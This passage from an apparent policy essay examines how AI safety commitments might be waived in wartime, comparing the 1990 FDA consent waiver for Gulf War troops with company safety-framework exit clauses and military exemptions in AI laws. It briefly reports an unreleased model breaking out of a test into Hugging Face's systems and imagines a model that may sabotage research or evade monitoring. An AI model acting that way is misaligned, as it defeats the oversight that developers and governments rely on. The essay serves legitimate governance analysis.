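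Congress can remove this protection. *Youngstown* determines which branch may coerce a company, and it gives the company no right to finish its safety tests. A wartime Congress could amend the DPA to explicitly cover retraining and early delivery, which would defeat both Baker's objection and the major questions argument. The company could still bring free speech claims and seek compensation for property the government took. Congress passed the original Act in 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began.

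The Supreme Court decided the steel case 55 days after the seizure, which is very fast by its standards, and the government could then return the mills essentially unchanged. If a developer handed over an untested model and won its case as quickly, the government could delete its copies, but the ruling could not undo any harm the model had already done or recover weights that an enemy had stolen in the meantime.

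## The Gulf War, 1990–1991: consent to experimental drugs waived

Before the war with Iraq, the Pentagon asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American medicines, to let it give troops two drugs without each soldier's consent. The FDA had not approved either drug for the intended use. President Truman had seized the steel mills first and left the courts to object, but the Pentagon went to the regulator before acting. The FDA rewrote its consent rule in under four months and had granted both waivers by 8 January 1991, nine days before the air war began.

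### The right to refuse

The consent rule dates from 1962, when Congress tightened drug law after thalidomide, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Manufacturers now had to show that a new drug worked. Until they did, the drug was "investigational", and anyone who gave it to people had to tell them so and get their consent. The same applied to an organized program that used an approved drug for a new purpose. The statute made an exception where the experts giving the drug "deem it not feasible" to obtain consent, or think that asking would be against the patient's interests. In its 1981 regulations, the FDA interpreted this exception narrowly, excusing a doctor from getting consent only if the patient's life was in danger, the patient could not communicate, there was no time to reach a representative, and no approved treatment was as likely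 to work.

Kelly (2023), in *Enhanced Engagement*, describes a 1964 agreement that let the military's surgeons general approve classified drug studies without filing the usual application with the FDA. A new agreement in 1987 put military studies under the FDA's consent regulations and declared the old exemptions no longer necessary, but it barely covered what would happen in a war.

### Why the Pentagon wanted relief

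Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. It had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Kurdish civilians, and American planners thought it might also use botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism.

The Pentagon wanted to use pyridostigmine bromide to protect troops from soman, a nerve agent that acts too fast for antidotes alone to work. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that controls the muscles. Pyridostigmine shields some of that enzyme by temporarily binding to it, but a soldier has to take the tablets before the attack. Doctors had prescribed the drug since 1955 for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, at up to 1,500 milligrams a day, and the military wanted to give 90. The second product, botulinum toxoid, was a vaccine that laboratory workers had received for about two decades. Both had fairly good safety records. Nobody had shown that either would protect people from a weapon,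 because researchers could not ethically poison volunteers to test them. The evidence for pyridostigmine came from monkeys and other animals.

Officials from the two agencies met on 30 August. According to Rettig's *The History of the Interim Rule* (1999), a study for the Pentagon by the research organization RAND, the department could have argued that Congress wrote the drug law for commerce and never meant it to govern defense against chemical weapons. But Enrique Mendez, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, decided not to act without the FDA's agreement. Rettig thinks the department may have wanted a civilian agency to ratify its decision. At the same meeting, the FDA asked who would decide if it refused a drug that the Pentagon wanted to use. Nobody had an answer, but the question never had to be resolved because the FDA agreed to both drugs.

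Mendez made the formal request on 30 October, in a letter that the FDA reprinted in full. He accepted informed consent in peacetime but wrote that "military combat is different". He argued that a commander could not excuse a soldier from the mission for refusing a drug, and could not justify sending the soldier into a gas attack unprotected, where a casualty would endanger the rest of the unit. Mendez also proposed limits on the power he requested, including a time limit and a separate decision on each drug by the FDA's commissioner.

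### The interim rule and the two waivers

The FDA largely accepted his argument. Its *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990) took effect on 21 December, the day it was published, and the public could comment only afterward. The rule let the commissioner decide that consent was "not feasible" in a particular military operation involving combat or the immediate threat of it. He could do so only if withholding the drug would be against the soldiers' own best interests and no satisfactory alternative existed. An ethics board also had to approve using the drug without consent. Each waiver lapsed after a year or when the operation ended, whichever came first, though the Pentagon could ask for a renewal.

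FDA reviewers noticed that Army manuals implied that studies in humans had proved pyridostigmine effective, and the Pentagon had to supply a sheet saying that the evidence came from animals. Randolph Wykoff, an FDA official, told Congress in 1998 that reviewers had returned the information for troops several times for changes, and that the military was supposed to give it to them verbatim, either aloud or in writing.

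The ethics review was weaker than it looked. After the war, the FDA learned that one military board had recommended giving the toxoid only with consent. A second military board had then approved its use without consent, and it is unclear whether that board knew of the first board's recommendation.

### What happened in the Gulf

More than 250,000 troops took pyridostigmine tablets. The Pentagon counted only about 8,000 doses of botulinum toxoid, which went to units it thought most at risk. The better data on side effects come from one Army corps that told 41,650 soldiers to take the tablets. About half had side effects, mostly tolerable, and the tablets led to 483 visits to clinics or aid stations.

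The FDA had waived consent for pyridostigmine largely because the Pentagon agreed to tell all the troops what they were taking. FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999) concluded that the Pentagon had not distributed the information sheet as the waiver required, and that as a result some soldiers took the wrong amount or ignored the order. The tablets also lacked the label the FDA had specified.

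Rettig attributes much of this to haste. The waivers came only about a week before the war, and instructions had to pass through several offices on their way to the Gulf. But Government Executive's *Gulf War Drug Experiment* (1996) quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said the department made a "conscious decision" not to tell the troops, for fear of alerting Iraq to American defenses. If he was right, the department chose not to do what it had promised the regulator.

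Commanders had too little of the toxoid for everyone, so they made vaccination voluntary. This undercut the Pentagon's case for the waiver, which assumed that the troops' safety required vaccinating every member of a chosen group, regardless of individual preference. The FDA later reasoned that because vaccination was voluntary, the military should have obtained and documented consent in the ordinary way. It found that the military had not routinely done so.

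Records were poor for both products. Soldiers took the tablets themselves, so no medic recorded the doses, and some vaccination cards listed only "vaccine A" or "vaccine B". Robert Belihar, the chief surgeon in the theater, said the secrecy about vaccines was meant to hide the battle plan, because the pattern of vaccination could have revealed how commanders would use each unit.

### *Doe v. Sullivan*

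On 11 January 1991 a soldier in Saudi Arabia, under the name John Doe, sued to stop the military from giving him the drugs without his consent. A district judge dismissed the case within three weeks, ruling that using the drugs was a military decision that courts should not review.

The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Doe v. Sullivan* on 16 July 1991, more than four months after the ceasefire. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg held that courts could review the rule because a civilian agency had issued it under a civilian statute, but Doe still lost. He argued that consent was "not feasible" only when a patient was unable to give it, which is how the FDA had read the phrase until the month before he sued. The court found the phrase ambiguous enough to cover cases where combat made it impracticable to obtain consent, and under the doctrine of the time it deferred to any reasonable reading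 by the agency. Doe's lawyer had conceded that the case would fail if the statute was ambiguous. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a judge would now have to interpret such a phrase independently.

The court also rejected Doe's constitutional claim. It accepted that people normally have a right to refuse serious medical treatment, but held that the safety of other troops and the success of the operation outweighed that right in this war. Judge Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the court had nothing left to decide because the war was over.

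Ginsburg noted that the rule did not require the Pentagon to publish its requests or the FDA to publish its decisions, so soldiers might be unable to sue until they had already taken the drug. A secret waiver of an AI model's safety test would create the same problem, and outsiders would be even less likely to discover it than soldiers who had to take the drug themselves.

### The dispute over veterans' illness

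After the war, tens of thousands of veterans reported fatigue, pain, poor sleep and memory loss. DVIDS's *Pentagon Projects More Judicious Use of Nerve Agent Drug* summarizes an October 1999 RAND review, which found that pyridostigmine might cause such lasting symptoms in some people but that the research was inconclusive. Defense leaders still defended issuing the tablets, according to *White House Sets Rules for Use of Investigational Drugs* (1999).

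Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented Doe, had a different complaint, that pyridostigmine could make the standard antidotes less effective against two other nerve agents, sarin and VX, and that the information for troops left this out. The FDA eventually approved the drug against soman on animal evidence, as Pink Sheet's *Nerve Gas Agent Pyridostigmine Is First Approval Under Animal Efficacy Rule* reports. The approval supports the Pentagon's original judgment about soman but does not address the complaint about sarin and VX.

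Better records might have helped show whether the tablets made people ill. A presidential committee concluded in 1996 that anyone was unlikely ever to establish reliably who had received which product. The committee thought the two agencies had deliberated carefully before the war, and it criticized most harshly what they did afterward. A regulator that waives a rule in an emergency needs to know later whether the waiver was right, and the Pentagon had failed to collect much of the evidence.

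### From the FDA to the president

The Pentagon gave up the waivers on 15 March 1991, so troops quickly regained their right to refuse, but the "interim" rule that allowed them stayed in force for almost nine years. In July 1997 the FDA wrote to the Pentagon about "significant deviations" from FDA regulations during the war. It said the department still had not corrected its procedures when it gave troops in Bosnia an unlicensed vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis. When the FDA then asked the public what to do about the rule, 119 of 134 comments called for its repeal.

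In 1997 Congress required the military to tell troops when it gave them an investigational drug, and a 1998 law moved the power to waive consent from the FDA's commissioner to the president. In October 1999 the FDA revoked the old rule and issued stricter criteria for the president to apply. The ethics board had to include at least three people from outside the federal government. The secretary of defense had to certify that the military would track every dose, train the people involved and follow up on their health. The Pentagon also had to announce each waiver publicly, as far as secrecy allowed.

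The 1998 law let the president waive consent on any of three grounds: that obtaining it was not feasible, that it was against the soldiers' interests, or that it was "not in the interests of national security". The FDA's criteria governed the first two, but the statute set no standard for the third. Congress has since removed the first two, leaving national security as the only ground in the U.S. Code. A waiver is now politically harder for a president because he must sign it himself, but the law no longer requires him to find that the drug is good for the soldiers who take it.

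The statute has had some force in wartime. In 2003, the year American troops invaded Iraq, a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from giving troops an anthrax vaccine without their consent, in part because the FDA had not clearly approved it against inhaled anthrax. Kelly quotes the judge as doubting that asking for consent would disrupt the military. The judge added that the Pentagon could seek a presidential waiver if it did. These troops had a law written specifically for their situation, unlike John Doe, who lost because Congress had used a vague phrase in 1962.

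### Emergency use authorization

In 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress created the emergency use authorization, later used for the first Covid-19 vaccines. Once the government has declared a qualifying emergency, the FDA can allow an unapproved product if there is reason to believe it may work, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. People must normally be free to refuse it. U.S. Code's *Emergency use products* (2010) lets only the president withdraw that option from troops, again on grounds of national security. A 2017 law widened the military's access to such authorizations.

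This is a better way to relax a rule than the one the FDA improvised in 1990. Legislators set the lower standard before the emergency, with time to debate it, and the regulator still examines each product. A law on AI could do the same by stating which tests a regulator may and may not shorten in a war, and when the permission ends. The drawback is that officials will probably use a ready-made procedure more often than one they have to invent, and Congress can widen the procedure later, as it did in 2017.

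### How close the precedent is

Of the historical cases so far, this is the closest to AI regulation. No safety law covered TNT at Silvertown, and no rule covered the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. In 1990 the FDA, an experienced regulator, had a clear rule that protected people from an unproven technology, and it lawfully set the rule aside at the military's request. It did this before the fighting started, even though Iraq could not threaten the United States with defeat. In a war with China the pressure would be much greater, and an AI regulator would probably have less experience and authority than the FDA had.

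However, the FDA gave up less than this comparison implies. It waived the soldiers' right to refuse but still reviewed the drugs' safety itself. The AI equivalent would be letting a developer deploy a model without telling the public, while still requiring the model to pass its tests. A government that wanted to skip the tests would be asking for considerably more than Mendez did.

The drugs were also a defense against a specific weapon, and they were meant to protect the same soldiers who bore the risk, so the FDA could make those soldiers' interests a condition of the waiver. An untested AI model might also help defend a country against cyberattacks, for instance, but if its operators lost control of it, it could harm people anywhere, including in countries that had no part in the war. No regulator could identify all of those people in advance or show that the risk was in each one's interest.

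A soldier who felt ill could stop taking the tablets, and most soldiers in the corps with good data took them for a week or less. A one-year limit on the waiver made sense for a product like that, but it would offer much less protection with an AI model, because an enemy could steal the weights during that year and keep using them after the waiver expired.

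## AI companies' safety frameworks and their exit clauses

An AI company can relax its own safety framework with a board vote or an even simpler procedure, whereas the Pentagon needed a new federal regulation in 1990 before it could give troops unapproved drugs without their consent. Several frameworks also state in advance when the company may do less than it has promised, usually when a competitor has gone ahead without similar safeguards. Of these exit clauses, the one in Anthropic's first framework came closest to describing a war.

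### The emergency clause of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company promised to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

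Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to set the warning threshold a sixfold increase below the dangerous level, so that a model that narrowly passed one test should not reach that level before the next.

In a list of procedural commitments, Anthropic wrote that it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in a "situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state or other clearly bad actor building more powerful AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful for stopping that actor. Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governmental authorities, and would explain its reasons publicly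 "to the extent possible".

Neither a war alone nor an enemy that was merely ahead would have met this description. But the rogue state was only an example, and Anthropic itself would have decided what else counted as an extreme emergency. The duty to consult a government would have been a weak check in wartime, when the government might well be asking for fewer restrictions.

The clause appears under the rules for amending the document, so it did not let Anthropic suspend the policy immediately. The board would have had to approve a looser version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and Anthropic would have had to put the change in the document before acting on it.

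In a footnote about ordinary competitors, Anthropic wrote that it would not count other companies' models when judging how much danger its own added, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". If other models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do the same.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, a promise Anthropic repeated in May 2025. But it also included an exit clause that did not depend on a rogue state. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's models would then add little to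 the total risk. If it lowered its requirements, the company would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally because it did not want to stop while less careful developers carried on. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The July 2026 text commits Anthropic to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make the same kind of argument. Anthropic will then match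 their precautions and delay the model until it has.

Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has plausibly doubled in speed because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year, which would normally take two years.

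Neither situation covers a close race against an opponent whose safeguards nobody can inspect, which is what a war between the United States and China would probably look like. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to pause.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a safety roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In the reports, it must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve each report. If they want to go ahead with a model largely because the danger exists anyway, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report.

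The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped develop such policies in 2023, says one original aim was to create "forcing functions". A company that cannot train its next model until it has built certain protections has a strong reason to build them quickly. Published goals may have some of the same effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company planned to have an automated system by January 2027 that was at least as good as outside bounty hunters at finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It reported success in October 2026, almost three months early. This is only one example, and Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

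Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by November 2026 Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. The obvious complaint about the February revision is that it releases Anthropic from its promise to pause in most cases where competitors are not pausing, which is when the promise matters most. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard was supposed to stop the next model, whereas missing a roadmap goal now embarrasses the company.

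The 2024 exit clause already took careless competitors into account, so the change was less abrupt than it sounds. But that version required Anthropic to pause unless it could justify an exception. Anthropic now has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty about them counts against a pause instead of for one.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and the Astra pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI will not release it without sufficient safeguards. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards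 must be.

OpenAI's own framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

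OpenAI's public summary of the framework mentions only a competitor that releases such a system. The full clause also covers a competitor that has developed one without releasing it, which would matter in a war because an enemy would probably keep its best model secret. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, among other things, when the framework appeared.

The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than its competitor limits how far two companies with the same clause could lower their safeguards in response to each other. If company A lowers its safeguards to just above company B's, B's are still weaker, so B cannot use A as an excuse to lower them. The reductions stop there unless a third developer has no safeguards at all. A and B could then both lower theirs much further, provided they judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. An enemy's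 military laboratory could easily be that third developer, or American companies could believe that it was.

OpenAI had to apply its rule on Critical models in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20 percent more computing power.

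On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release. So the rule had a real effect during intense commercial competition. But OpenAI decides for itself when it has specified good enough safeguards, so it can make a halt as short as it likes. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite only when Astra already seemed to be there. Late that September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and that the company was still working on rules for this.

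### Who can change the text

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must list the changes and publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

OpenAI's chief executive, or their appointee, makes all final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse these decisions, but an internal Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure, with no notice period. In a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. This commitment may be more binding, because some AI laws require developers to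 follow the frameworks they publish.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also had frameworks by 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", and the February 2025 version warns that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, assesses risk by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relies more on numerical scores. All three companies can amend their frameworks without outside consent.

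| Framework | What triggers stricter measures | What gives the company room |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that could replace its research staff or has doubled the pace of AI progress; separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | No promise to delay a highly capable model unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or all competitors are demonstrably careful |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High capability (before release) or Critical capability (during development) | May lower its safeguards if a competitor has confirmed weaker ones, but must stay above that competitor |
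| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A critical capability level in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | May not adopt protocols that other organizations do not adopt |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | If a competitor's model already enables the attack, Meta's no longer does so uniquely |
| xAI, August 2025 | Failure to reach set scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | May give a model's full functions only to trusted users, including government agencies |

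Google DeepMind's exit clause is the broadest, because it doesn't require the company to confirm anything about a competitor or to stay safer than one. Meta's is the least conspicuous, because it reads like a technical definition. The test is whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack, so a competitor's release can loosen Meta's rule without any decision to loosen it.

### Google's pledge on weapons

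In February 2025, Google gave up a different kind of promise when it removed from its AI principles a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It had published the list in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

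The pledge was a usage restriction rather than a safeguard. On the day Google dropped it, Google DeepMind published a new version of its safety framework with more detailed security recommendations.

Google and Anthropic both changed their policies when there was no great-power war and no government had ordered them to. Google cited competition between countries, and Anthropic cited competition between developers. In a war with China, these would become the same reason, because the competing developers would belong to the enemy. Neither case shows how much further a company would go in wartime, but it could use the same justifications again.

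### A failed test during a war

Suppose the United States and China are at war, and American intelligence agencies believe a Chinese lab is a few weeks ahead of every American lab. An American developer has just trained a model that can do AI research without human help. The developer's testers cannot show that the model won't sabotage their work or evade their monitoring, but the armed forces want it immediately.

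Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would have stopped training. If the model had already passed the next danger level, staff would have locked down access to its weights, and senior executives would have met to consider deleting them. The emergency clause allowed an exception, but someone would have had to argue that the Chinese laboratory was reckless enough to cause a global catastrophe, and a lead of a few weeks is not evidence of that. The board would also have had to approve a new text.

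Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic would have no commitment to delay because it would meet neither condition for one. It is not in the lead, and it cannot have strong evidence that a secret enemy program is taking good precautions. If its case for proceeding rests largely on the danger from China, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. But the policy also provides for decisions to use a model inside the company between reports, which the next report then reviews. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significantly greater risks of this kind, and could redact whatever national security law required. If the model is highly capable and the report is heavily redacted, Anthropic must also ask an outside reviewer to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, but the armed forces might have been using the model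 for weeks by then.

The result would be different if the model had failed a test of its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain those safeguards whatever its competitors do. It allows exemptions from its filters for trusted users, and a military laboratory might well qualify, but Anthropic could not drop the filters for everyone without rewriting the policy.

As written, OpenAI's framework is stricter. A model that does AI research better than any human scientist is classed as Critical, so OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The competitor clause would not lift the halt, because OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the Chinese model exists, and intelligence agencies only believe that it does. OpenAI would also have to show publicly that its safeguards were better than those of an enemy laboratory, using evidence that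 would almost certainly be classified. But the chief executive can accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf, and only the board could reverse that decision. An executive who wanted to proceed would probably rely on this authority rather than the competitor clause.

Google DeepMind could cite the lack of similar protocols in China. The failure would not trigger Meta's 2025 framework, which covered cyber, chemical and biological attacks but not loss of control. xAI's framework would count against deployment if the model also missed the company's honesty threshold. That threshold was lenient, because a model passed if it lied in fewer than half the cases on a standard test.

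A company could amend its safety framework if it found the terms inconvenient. California gives companies 30 days to publish and justify such a change, which is longer than the supposed Chinese lead.

None of these clauses requires a company to hand its model over to the government. But if a developer's framework let it proceed when a competitor was ahead, the developer would find it harder to resist a Defense Production Act order by arguing that an untested model was unfinished.

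### The case for flexible commitments

The argument for these clauses is that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may take the lead and produce the same dangerous technology a little later. The careful company would also lose its best models, much of its ability to study how such models fail, and much of its influence over regulators and competitors.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wants developers to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His argument against stopping has force. A rigid promise to stop also carries a risk, because a company that broke it in the first month of a war would damage the credibility of safety commitments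 more than one that had stated its conditions beforehand.

But the argument depends on the company remaining more careful than its competitors, and every safeguard it drops to keep up makes it less careful. The argument is therefore a better reason to keep developing AI than to skip a test. OpenAI's requirement to stay above the competitor's level reflects this distinction, while Anthropic's policy sets no such minimum when the company doesn't know what its competitors are doing. The argument also assumes that the careful company doesn't speed up the race by taking part. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks the benefits of leading by example outweigh this.

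American companies can learn a good deal about one another from published reports, departing employees and the models themselves. In wartime, they would know much less about an enemy's laboratory, and the people supplying the estimates would have reasons to assume the worst. The scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to build a bomb before Germany did were racing an effort that Germany had largely given up. A clause that applies when a company *believes* it is behind could therefore release the company from its promise even though its opponent was not ahead, or was being more careful than anyone thought.

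Both companies say the real solution is to bind everyone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes to slow development through collective action among the leading laboratories, with governments changing incentives and encouraging international cooperation. Amodei wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and he wants coordination with China on safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also plans to publish a policy proposal on the pace of development. Even during a war, the American government could impose such limits on American developers, but it could not impose them on the enemy and might not want to restrict its own developers unless the enemy took part.

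A company can also do more than its framework requires, so the framework's wording is an imperfect guide to what the company will do. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorized hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone nine months earlier, but it delayed this model without waiting for its competitors.

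The delay was also about as easy as such a decision gets. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The delay applied to general release, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That would not by itself prevent the company from using a model internally or supplying it to selected customers. A wartime delay would be harder, because the armed forces would be the customer and the government could try to order the company to deliver the model.

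## AI laws, military rules and their exceptions for war

How well an AI rule would hold up in a war depends partly on what it takes to lift it. A company can rewrite its own safety framework, but changing a statute takes a legislature's vote. Most AI statutes don't cover military use, however, so nobody would need to lift them for the military. The rules that do apply to military AI in the United States are largely the Pentagon's own, and an official can waive or replace them.

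### Laws that leave war out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI products sold or used in the EU, including those made by American developers. Its most detailed rules are for "high-risk" AI systems, which are finished products for uses such as screening job applicants or running a power grid. Companies that make general-purpose models, on which many such products run, have separate duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must give technical information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for severe risks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

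Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army.

The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use products, which have both military and civilian customers. A recital (an explanatory passage that guides courts but creates no duties of its own) explains how the Act treats them. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army must comply with the Act, but the army's use of the system stays exempt. An army's use of a civilian product it has modified is also exempt. If a police force or civilian agency later uses a military system, even temporarily, it must make sure the system complies.

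A developer with a model on sale in Europe therefore could not avoid its duties by also selling the model to an army, but it might avoid them by building a separate version for the army alone. A lawyer could still argue that a general-purpose model stays covered even if only soldiers use it, because the exemption refers only to "AI systems", while two nearby paragraphs on research refer to "AI systems or AI models". I doubt that argument would have much effect in wartime, because the same article does not affect member states' powers over national security.

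Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. European law would therefore place few limits on a model that an American developer trained and delivered only to the Pentagon.

Exempt systems developed during a war could also remain in use after it ends. Several experts interviewed in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) worry about military systems that later move into civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking a system at that point is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defense systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that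 are "de facto mandatory". However, no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to EU-funded military AI projects after they end.

The Act's exemption may be narrower than it looks. Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points to a conflict between the exemption and earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, and a future judgment could bring the Act into line with those rulings. In 2020 the court held that EU privacy law still applied when a government ordered telephone companies to hand over data for national security. By the same reasoning, a private AI developer might still have some duties under the Act while working for a defense ministry.

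California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but it does not exempt developers that work for the federal government. If the Pentagon runs a model on its own servers, the resulting risks are probably outside the law. If a company loses control of the same model while training it, the law should still apply because the activity is the company's. In wartime, a developer would therefore have an incentive to describe as much of its work as possible as federal activity.

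China's main rules on generative AI, which seven agencies issued in 2023, cover services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They explicitly exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and many of the requirements concern political content. A model built for the Chinese military would not be a public service, so the rules would not apply to it. American officials would therefore be wrong to assume that these rules are slowing a Chinese military laboratory or that China has had to scrap them.

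### Rules an official can lift

The AI Act has an emergency procedure for the systems it covers. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its maker normally has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, a national regulator may authorize a system before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure. Armies do not need this procedure, but it could matter on the home front, for instance if a power company wanted a new system to ration electricity after an attack.

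The regulator may grant permission before the formal assessment is finished, but only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue without undue delay. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the permission withdrawn. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and request permission afterward. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. Article 46 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not let developers of general-purpose models skip or delay their testing duties.

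A government that wanted to go further could turn to the EU treaty. *Article 347* requires member states to consult one another about measures that one of them "may be called upon to take" in a war, or amid serious international tension that threatens war. This implies that states will sometimes depart from the common market's rules, and a government could rely on the article before any fighting began. But under Article 348 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the Commission or another member state can take a government that misuses this power directly to the Court of Justice. The court rules in private, so the public might learn little about which AI rules a government had set aside or why.

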